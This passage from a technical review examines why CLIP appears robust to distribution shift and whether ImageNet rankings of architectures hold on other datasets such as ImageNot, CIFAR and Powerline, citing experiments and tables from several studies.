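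Earlier experiments had largely ruled out the number of training images as the cause of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions by training two models on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a small CLIP model with the photographs' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which they had recovered, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the class labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%, but on most of the shifted test sets both kinds of model followed the same line relating shifted accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised the CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. Captions alone therefore do not make a model robust if the images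 come from ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues also tried over a hundred ways of naming the classes, including captions padded with random words. Some increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, much as mixing in random guesses would. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2, as the line predicts, would score about 56% and 48% if it guessed at random on 30% of the images. AlexNet scores 56.5% and 44.0%, so the guessing network would appear four points more robust.

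Some contrastive methods train a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, which requires no captions. Fang and colleagues tested several such methods on ImageNet's photographs and found little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the kind of images it was trained on. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs. They first trained a network on the images alone, with one of the caption-free contrastive methods. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million photographs, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were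 more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more varied training images. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to use such images without labelling them by hand.

The main weakness of this evidence is that all these accuracies are far below the 76% of OpenAI's model. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, argue that a trend among weak models may not hold among strong ones if the training method changes. They too trained ordinary classifiers on labels found by searching captions for class names. The effect of the training method depended on the dataset. Classifiers trained on the web collections LAION-15M and CC-12M were sometimes more robust than CLIP-style models trained on the same data, but those trained on YFCC were always less robust.

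Results also depend on which images are chosen from a collection. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% on average on the shifted sets. When trained on 2.2 million images whose captions contained a class name, it scored 16.7% and 10.8%. The two studies differ on how much the training method contributes, but both found that a classifier can match the robustness of CLIP-style models without learning directly from captions, at least on some datasets.

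### Look-alikes of the test images in the training data

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images may contain some very like those in the test sets. If so, CLIP's high scores on sketches would partly reflect similar sketches in its training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those that had a copy there.

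This correlation doesn't prove that the look-alikes caused the high scores, because a common object drawn in a common way may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a look-alike. The researchers therefore removed look-alikes from a training set of 199 million deduplicated LAION images plus ImageNet's training photographs, and retrained CLIP. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training photograph was. The remaining data was no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training photographs are.

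| Look-alikes removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Of all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Removing training images that closely resembled the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that benchmark by about 5 points. A standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% there, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points.

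Deleting only the training images that resemble test images may remove a sketch of a dog but leaves sketches of other animals, from which CLIP can still learn what sketches look like. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images as natural pictures, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether a picture preserved fine textures such as fur. They then trained classifiers on some of these labels to sort the rest of LAION, keeping only images that the classifiers could place with about 98% precision. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures.

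At least 7.9% of the LAION images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. After the 2023 experiment removed all the look-alikes, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were still renditions. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when trained only on LAION-Natural. The researchers conclude that training images in the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance on drawings.

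The two results are compatible. Copies of particular test images explain little of CLIP's lead on drawings, but training on drawings in general explains much more. CLIP is still a better choice than a ResNet for classifying drawings, because it does classify them more accurately. The ImageNet-R ranking is weaker evidence of how well the models would classify images in a style missing from the training data.

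CLIP's lead on ObjectNet is unlikely to come from familiarity with drawings, because ObjectNet consists of ordinary photographs. ObjectNet images are about as similar to their closest matches in ImageNet as to those in LAION, and removing the look-alikes from the training data left CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet unchanged. The 2023 study suggests that the diversity of the training images is a likely cause but did not test this.

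### Fine-tuning on ImageNet reverses the order

Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image encoder fixed and fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's labelled training photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

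*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) repeated this experiment and also fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights. The table compares these models with the zero-shot model and an averaged model, in which each weight is halfway between its zero-shot and fully fine-tuned values.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
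|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| New last layer | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Excluding the averaged model, the fully fine-tuned model ranks first on ImageNet, the model with a new last layer second and the zero-shot model third. The order is the same on ImageNetV2 (a Kendall's tau of 1) and exactly reversed on each of the other four test sets (a tau of −1). Choosing among the three by ImageNet accuracy would give the worst model for drawings, for household objects in odd poses and for photographs that older networks misclassify. The zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models differ by almost ten points on ImageNet, so sampling noise can't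 explain the reversal.

Radford and colleagues suspected, but did not claim to know, that fine-tuning has this effect because the network picks up patterns that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere. The gain on ImageNetV2 fits this explanation, because that set copies ImageNet's way of collecting and labelling photographs. Earlier work on relabelling points to one such pattern, since strong networks learn which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Radford and colleagues also found that effective robustness falls gradually as the number of labelled ImageNet photographs grows. A last layer fitted to 16 photographs per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

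Fine-tuning doesn't always remove all of the robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared many CLIP models and found that a significant part survives.

Fine-tuning settings can affect accuracy more on shifted images than on ImageNet. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, increasing the learning rate tenfold changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 8 points. In Miller and colleagues' experiments with networks trained from scratch, by contrast, tuning moved models along the line. Zero-shot CLIP starts well above the line, and stronger fine-tuning brings it closer, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which settings to use.

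### Averaging the old and new weights

The averaged model in the table uses a method that Wortsman and colleagues call WiSE-FT. If θ₀ are the zero-shot weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that runs as fast as either of the originals. With α = 0.5 it beats both of them on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

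When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models gives the same result as averaging their class scores. The two models make different mistakes, and the average tends to follow the model with the wider gap between its highest and second-highest scores, which tends to be the better one. On ImageNet the fine-tuned model usually has the wider gap, while on most of the shifted sets the zero-shot model does.

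This explanation doesn't fully cover averaging all the weights, because a deep network's output is not proportional to its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why this happens.

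Averaging also helps models other than CLIP. It improved a fine-tuned BASIC-L model by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by more than 7 on the shifted sets. It also helped a network trained on a large labelled dataset without captions, though the gain there was about 2 points. The averaged CLIP model beat the fine-tuned one by 9.0 and 23.2 points on the two sets of video frames.

The best value of α varies between test sets, and finding it requires labelled images from the new source. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new images. For the model in the table, choosing α using the shifted results would raise their average by only another half a point.

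### Effective robustness depends on the reference test set

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as its reference, which is natural for models trained on ImageNet but not for models trained on web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of reference can determine which group of models looks more robust.

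"Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data" (Shi et al., 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. YFCC has no class labels, so the paper built a second reference test set from held-out YFCC images, labelled by matching their captions to ImageNet's class names. When ImageNetV2 accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models. When it was plotted against accuracy on the YFCC test set, the order was mostly reversed. Each group does relatively badly on the reference set it was not trained for, so the accuracy predicted from that set is low and easy to exceed.

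Shi and colleagues therefore used both reference sets at once. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two, they predict its accuracy on the new images by

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

on the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used. They fit the constants *w*ₓ, *w*ᵧ and *b* to all the models together. The line becomes a plane. They repeated this for CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images. The table gives the average effective robustness, in points, over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

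| Models | ImageNet as the only reference | Both reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet, compared with YFCC models | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| Trained on ImageNet, compared with LAION models | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The plane also fits much better than the line. In the comparison with LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two references together explained 98%.

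Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once the comparison accounts for their training data. This changes the explanation for CLIP's lead, but zero-shot CLIP still scores 51 points higher than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R, whichever reference set is used.

There is also reason to doubt that the second reference is neutral. By the 2024 study's estimates, between 8% and 14% of LAION's images are renditions, so a test set drawn from LAION probably contains drawings too. A model's accuracy on it would partly measure how well the model handles drawings, and controlling for that accuracy would remove some of the skill that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were built to test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that test sets such as ImageNet-R may be more familiar to models trained on web data.

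The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. It fits the averaged networks poorly because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a network made by averaging two others. WiSE-FT models pretrained on LAION kept 4.7 points of effective robustness with both references, down from 8.3. Given that uncertainty, Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the result.

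### Newer models on ImageNet and its variants

Since 2021, zero-shot models have improved faster on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The largest Perception Encoder model makes 39% fewer mistakes than CLIP on ImageNet and 57% fewer on the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet. CLIP was a few points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the Perception Encoder model is a few points more accurate on ObjectNet.

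Part of the reason is that wrong labels in ImageNet limit how high an accurate classifier can score. If about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, a classifier that always named an object in the picture would score at most about 88%. The best of the nine encoders in the DINOv3 comparison scores 89.3%, so it probably matches some of the wrong labels. Above about 85%, a higher score may reflect a better fit to ImageNet's labels as much as better recognition.

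The same nine encoders' scores differ much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and ObjectNet changes their ranking more than ImageNetV2 does. ObjectNet is therefore the more useful test for choosing among current encoders. The best zero-shot models have little room to improve on the shared classes, but they have more on the full set of 313 classes.

General-purpose chat models are the newest kind of model trained without ImageNet's labels. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the original labels, below the 74.2% that Recht and colleagues measured for VGG-19 with batch normalisation, an updated version of a 2014 network. The two figures come from separate studies with different procedures, and the tie between CLIP and the ResNet-101 is another good reason not to conclude that VGG-19 would recognise more objects in other photographs.

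## Architectures retrained from scratch on other datasets

Zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-101 were equally accurate on ImageNet but differed widely on other test sets, largely because they were trained on different images. Nearly all the networks that kept their ranking on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet were trained on ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of that ranking is due to their architectures and how much to the training images.

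Testing ImageNet-trained networks on new datasets can't show whether their ranking depends on the choice of ImageNet for training. Suppose DenseNet beats VGG on ImageNet because its layout happens to suit photographs of one centred object. Both networks keep their ImageNet weights on the new test set, so the results still reflect DenseNet's advantage in learning from ImageNet. Only retraining both on another dataset can show whether DenseNet would have beaten VGG if researchers in 2012 had chosen that dataset instead.

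### Five things that earlier tests kept from ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt list five confounds in the earlier evidence, shared features that could by themselves keep model rankings stable. They built the ImageNot dataset to remove all five.

| Kept from ImageNet | Example | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs | ImageNet-C distorts the validation set | Other pictures |
| Their source | ImageNetV2 also comes from Flickr | Pictures from across the web |
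| The labelling procedure | ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's | Captions, with no human labelling |
| The classes | ObjectNet scores use only shared classes | None of ImageNet's classes |
| The trained weights | All three of these test sets | Training from random weights |

ObjectNet escapes the first three, but its published rankings still rest on ImageNet's classes and on weights trained with ImageNet.

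### How ImageNot was built

The raw material is LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5 billion web images with captions. Salaudeen and Hardt chose the classes in eight steps:

1. Find every WordNet noun concept that occurs in the captions.
2. Remove the concepts that ImageNet uses.
3. Drop concepts with too few captioned images.
4. Keep only the most specific concepts left, so that no class is a kind of another.
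5. Remove concepts that a text classifier flags as offensive.
6. Discard captions that name more than one class.
7. Measure how close each caption is to the concept's dictionary definition, and drop concepts whose best captions average below 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match).
8. Take the 1,000 concepts with the highest average.

Each class then gets the 1,000 images whose captions best match its definition, as measured by the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa processes only text and was not trained on ImageNet, so it can't favour images that look like ImageNet's. An indirect link to ImageNet remains, because LAION's makers kept only images that CLIP scored as matching their captions, and CLIP's developers knew ImageNet well. Salaudeen and Hardt respond that a collection this large won't be too similar to ImageNet.

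The two datasets look different. A classifier trained to tell them apart gets 97% of images right, although it could do so using superficial signs such as watermarks. Their class lists have a similar structure because both come from WordNet. No class appears in both lists, but 23% of the parent concepts do.

ImageNot almost certainly has more varied classes than ImageNet, although Salaudeen and Hardt make conflicting statements about this. One of their sentences gives ImageNet the higher diversity within a class, while others give it to ImageNot. They probably mistook high similarity for high diversity in that one sentence, because they measured how alike the images of a class are and report that images of an ImageNet class tend to be more alike. ImageNot's concepts are also broader, with a median WordNet depth of 8 against ImageNet's 10. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet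 Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet from LAION captions and found that the original's classes were far more uniform.

### Nine architectures in the same order

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures on ImageNot, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2. They used published networks for the ImageNet ranking.

Architectures designed for ImageNet don't train well on ImageNot without some adjustment. To avoid tuning towards the known ImageNet ranking, the ImageNot paper limited the adjustments in advance to the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every architecture was tuned over the same set of values, with the same number of runs and the same maximum training length. The set could be widened only if some architecture failed to train at all.

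All nine networks ranked in the same order on the new dataset, ImageNot, as on ImageNet, with a Kendall's tau of 1. Their accuracies relative to AlexNet's on the same dataset also matched closely. When the ImageNot ratios are plotted against the ImageNet ratios, the points follow a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

The slope depends on this choice of measure. Accuracy runs from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, which allows a rough comparison of the whole distance from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2:

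| Progress from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of accuracies | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| Gain in percentage points | 28 | 20 |
| Share of mistakes removed | 65% | 33% |

Measured by errors, a decade of design work brought about half as much improvement on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The size of the gaps between networks also changed between versions of the study. The 2024 version, which had fewer networks and a best accuracy of around 50%, found a slope of 0.46 when ImageNot accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, while the later figures imply about 0.7. The networks ranked in the same order in both versions.

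The ranking also held on average when Salaudeen and Hardt scored the networks on 17 versions of the test images, including blurred, rotated and colour-inverted ones.

The ImageNot paper also trained each architecture from scratch on CIFAR-10 three times. Accuracy ranged from 89% for AlexNet to 95% for ConvNeXt-L, which came out slightly ahead of EfficientNetV2-L, the best model on ImageNet. The error bars of these two overlap, as they do wherever else the order differs from ImageNet's. The order also held, within overlapping error bars, when networks with ImageNet or ImageNot weights were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although results for the best architectures varied a good deal between runs. Retraining only the last layer gave noisier results with ImageNot weights than with ImageNet weights, so ImageNot's uncleaned labels do seem to make a network a worse starting point for other tasks.

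### What nine milestones say about close competitors

Nine architectures can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so the match on ImageNet is not a coincidence. The order is fairly easy to reproduce, though. On ImageNet, AlexNet trails the original VGG-19, without batch normalisation, by about 16 points, more than half the gap between the worst and best of the nine. AlexNet also scores exactly 1 on both axes of the relative-improvement plot by definition, so it fixes one end of the line.

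The choice of architectures also matters, because Salaudeen and Hardt picked influential ones, treating inclusion in standard software libraries as a sign of influence. Architectures that did well on ImageNet but poorly on other images are less likely to be included. This selection favors architectures that transfer, so the success of these nine on a new dataset is weaker evidence about an architecture that has only recently topped ImageNet.

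The calculation for narrow groups of models on ObjectNet gives an idea of what to expect among close competitors. A correlation of 0.99 means that the line explains 98% of the variation. If the scatter stayed the same and the candidates spanned only a tenth of the range, about three points on ImageNet, that share would fall to

$$r^2 = \frac{0.98/100}{0.98/100 + 0.02} \approx 0.33$$

which corresponds to a tau of about 0.39. Three pairs in ten would then change places. Each architecture also has a single training recipe on ImageNot, so a small lead could belong to the recipe and not to the layout.

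I therefore think ImageNot is good evidence for preferring an architecture that leads by ten points, but very little evidence for preferring one that leads by one point. When the lead is that small, it makes more sense to train both architectures on the target images, or to use the one that needs less compute.

### Five hundred architectures on eight other datasets

*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) reached a much less reassuring answer by comparing 500 convolutional networks (CNNs) drawn at random from AnyNetX. Networks in this family all have four stages of layers and differ in 16 numbers, such as how many blocks each stage has and how wide they are. The sample includes only networks that need about 360 to 400 million arithmetic operations per image, roughly a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs. Because the networks need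 similar amounts of computation, none can outperform another simply by being much bigger.

They trained all 500 architectures from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's ρ, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1. The third column below converts ρ into the approximate share of architecture pairs that keep their ImageNet order, assuming normally distributed scores.

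| Dataset | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | Pairs in the same order | ρ with a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum specimens) | 291 | 0.97 | 92% | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 68% | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 66% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 100 | 0.48 | 66% | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracked or intact) | 2 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | 10 | −0.10 | 47% | 0.45 |
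| Natural (types of scene) | 6 | −0.38 | 37% | 0.19 |
| Powerline (present or absent) | 2 | −0.44 | 35% | 0.29 |

The zero correlation for Concrete means little, because every network got at least 99.5% right and there was nothing to rank. The negative correlations are harder to dismiss, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero and can't produce a strong reversal among 500 networks. On Powerline, a set of 8,000 aerial-landscape and infrared pictures with and without power lines, some of the best networks on ImageNet were among the worst. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that picking an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than picking at random for Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10. The difference is slight for CIFAR-10, where the correlation is −0.10.

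Architectures rank in almost the same order on images of pinned beetles as on ImageNet, though the beetles look nothing like ImageNet's photographs. They don't keep that order on CIFAR-10, which contains ordinary animals and vehicles. Resemblance to ImageNet's photographs therefore doesn't explain which datasets give a similar ranking.

### The number of classes

Insects has 291 classes, more than any of the others, which led Tuggener and colleagues to suspect that the number of classes affects the ranking. They trained all 500 networks on random subsets of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes. With 100 classes, the ranking was almost the same as on the full ImageNet. It differed more as the number of classes fell, and with two classes it was practically unrelated to the original. The last column of the table compares each dataset with the subset closest to it in number of classes. The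 average ρ rises from 0.19 with the full ImageNet to about 0.5, and none of the values is negative any more.

A subset with fewer classes also has fewer images, so they trained the networks on another version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each. Results on this version matched those on the small datasets slightly better than results on the full ImageNet did, but much less well than results on the ten-class subset. Most of the effect therefore comes from the number of classes.

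The effect of depth changes with the number of classes. Networks with more blocks make slightly fewer mistakes on the full ImageNet (a correlation of −0.21 between depth and error) but clearly more with five classes (0.51). Wider networks do better throughout, though the correlation between width and error weakens from −0.51 with 1,000 classes to −0.18 with two. A designer who follows ImageNet will tend to build deeper networks, which can be the wrong choice for a task with two or six classes. The number of classes doesn't explain everything, since the best networks on CIFAR-100 were also shallow.

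Short training could explain the low correlations with ImageNet, because deep networks may need longer. Tuggener and colleagues trained for only 10 to 30 passes through each dataset, and their CIFAR-10 error rates of 18% to 40% were poor. When they trained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, the best error fell below 10%, but the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly. On Powerline and Natural, they extended training for only the five best and five worst networks. The order of these networks barely changed, but they were also the least likely to change places. Tuggener and colleagues did not extend the ten passes through ImageNet, so the ImageNet ranking is less certain than the others.

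They also tested two other explanations, overfitting and random starting weights. The deeper networks did worse on the training images as well, so overfitting wasn't the cause. They then trained two middling architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10. The average errors were about 12% and 14.5%, and the two sets of results hardly overlapped, so random starting weights can't account for the differences across the 500 architectures.

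Pretraining on ImageNet reduces the disagreement between rankings. It sharply lowered error on Natural and Powerline and raised their correlation with ImageNet, although Powerline's correlation stayed near zero because almost every network was now very accurate. Error and correlation changed less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking reversals therefore matter most to people who train from scratch.

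### Why both results can be true

Salaudeen and Hardt gave ImageNot 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each to match ImageNet's scale. Tuggener and colleagues found that scale does the most to preserve the ranking of architectures. Insects, the dataset in their study closest to ImageNet in scale, agreed with ImageNet's ranking nearly as well as ImageNot did. ImageNot shows that the ranking survives new images, new classes and noisy labels, but it does not test a change in scale.

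CIFAR-10 is the only dataset that both studies used, and their results on it seem to conflict. The milestone architectures kept almost the same order as on ImageNet, while the random ones showed a slightly negative correlation. Longer training didn't remove the negative correlation, so the choice of networks is the likelier explanation. The milestones differ in size and come from successive generations of design, each of which fixed some general weakness of the one before, so an improvement that helps on every dataset will show up in their ranking. Tuggener and colleagues' networks share one basic design and one computing budget, and differ in how they divide it between depth and width. The best division may well depend on the dataset.

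ImageNot is reliable evidence on whether the progress from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2 was real. The situation that Tuggener and colleagues tested is much closer to that of an engineer choosing among many network layouts for a two-class inspection task on a phone with fixed resource limits.

### Small networks on seven datasets

In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) trained 11 mobile architectures from scratch on seven datasets, for 100 passes each and with nearly the same recipe throughout. The architectures were shrunk or selected to have roughly 2.5 million parameters each. In place of ImageNet, they used Imagenette, a ten-class subset.

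Based on the published accuracies, Kendall's tau between the networks' ranking on Imagenette and their rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, dog breeds and two scene datasets is 0.42 to 0.49, so roughly one pair of networks in four changes order. For skin lesions, tau is only 0.16. Much of that disagreement is noise, because seven of the 11 networks are within one percentage point of each other and the margin of error with 3,000 test images is about 1.5 points.

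ConvNeXt came last on five of the seven datasets, including Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. Its large version ranks second on ImageNet among Salaudeen and Hardt's architectures, behind EfficientNetV2. Evidently, an architecture's rank doesn't hold when its size and training recipe change drastically, even if the images still come from ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably predict accuracy on specialised datasets. Their evidence is indirect, because they used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and subsets of that kind changed the ranking of Tuggener and colleagues' networks. They propose a combined score, xScore, which rescales each dataset so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages a network's results and subtracts half their variance. EfficientNet scores highest at 0.96 and ConvNeXt lowest at 0.07. They also recommend a version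 with only four datasets, but they chose those datasets by how well they reproduced the ranking of these 11 networks, and they might not do so for a new set of networks.

Salaudeen and Hardt published ImageNot's class names and code but not its images, because researchers had found illegal images in LAION-5B. Another team would have to rebuild the dataset to rerun the experiment.

### Judging a benchmark by order instead of score

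Salaudeen and Hardt draw a general rule from their result: a benchmark that orders models reliably is a good one, even if accuracy falls sharply on other data. They support it with a thought experiment. Take two identical test sets and replace a different share of the labels in each with random ones. Models will score differently on the two, although both measure the same ability. If the share of random labels is *q* and there are 1,000 classes, a model whose accuracy would otherwise be *a* scores

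$$(1-q)\,a + \frac{q}{1000}$$

ImageNot's figures fit surprisingly well with a pattern in which every accuracy shrinks by practically the same factor, which preserves the models' order and the ratios between their accuracies. AlexNet falls from 57% on ImageNet to about 40% on ImageNot, and EfficientNetV2 from 85% to about 60%, a factor of about 0.7 in both cases. Mislabelled test images could cause this, but so could harder images or the effect of noisy labels on training.

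The argument requires errors that don't favour any model. ImageNet's wrong labels don't meet this condition, since Volkov and colleagues found that they favour networks trained on labels of the same kind.

Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that which other datasets count depends on the scope of the claim, and that a claim about image classification in general has to hold on essentially every version of the task. By that standard, Powerline and Natural are counterexamples to ImageNet's ranking as a general ranking of image classifiers. They don't contradict a narrower claim about sorting pictures into hundreds of kinds of object.

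Random errors have a cost even when they are fair to every model, because they shrink the gaps that a ranking depends on. A one-point lead on ImageNet becomes a lead of about 0.7 points on ImageNot, and accuracies near 60% are noisier than those near 85%. Separating two of the best networks with the same confidence would take nearly four times as many test images:

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{0.85 \times 0.15} \times \frac{1}{0.7^2} \approx 3.8$$

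ImageNot has 100 test images per class, twice as many as ImageNet's validation set. This is more than enough to rank ResNet above AlexNet, but too few to match ImageNet's precision when comparing two networks whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

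## Practical tasks: wildlife, satellite and medical images, and homes around the world

Most people with a practical task fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining brought some of Tuggener and colleagues' rankings closer to ImageNet's, so ImageNet rank might be a better guide for fine-tuned networks than it was for architectures trained from scratch.

### Twelve datasets collected from the web

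In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested the networks on 12 datasets covering everyday objects, food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes. The training sets had 2,040 to 75,750 images.

They trained only a new last layer on top of the ImageNet weights (fixed features), fine-tuned all the weights, or trained the architecture from scratch, and did all three for each network. The table gives the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets, both on the logit scale. The last column converts this correlation into the approximate share of network pairs that rank in the same order on both measures, assuming normally distributed scores.

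| Use of the network | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 | 95% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 91% |
| Trained from scratch | 0.55 | 69% |
| From scratch, five larger datasets | 0.86 | 83% |
| From scratch, seven datasets under 10,000 images | 0.29 | 59% |

The first two correlations are high given that the networks' ImageNet accuracies span only nine points. This is partly because each network's score is an average over 12 datasets, which smooths out the quirks of any one of them. The correlation is likely to be weaker on a single task.

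The 0.99 correlation also depends on how Kornblith and colleagues trained the networks. When they used weights downloaded from public collections, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four choices in the training recipe of the Inception networks, which other designers had copied. Two of these were dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels. Together, the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but they changed average accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. Kornblith and colleagues therefore retrained every network with the same settings. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the recipe.

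Starting from ImageNet weights barely raised accuracy on two small datasets with closely related classes, Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft. Fine-tuning Inception v4 instead of training it from scratch raised its accuracy from 92.7% to 93.3% on the cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on the aircraft. ImageNet's training set contains more car photographs than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), but it sorts them into ten broad classes such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Training on these broad labels does little to teach a network the details that separate two models of saloon, whereas ImageNet's many bird, cat and dog classes do prepare it for datasets of birds and pets.

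Better ImageNet architectures still scored higher on the car and aircraft datasets, even though their pretrained weights added little accuracy. Across the 12 datasets, fine-tuning also brought Inception v4 close to its best accuracy in about a seventeenth of the steps it needed when trained from scratch.

### Six datasets collected for a purpose

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead used six datasets whose images were collected to solve particular problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4), and searched for the best training settings for each network on each task.

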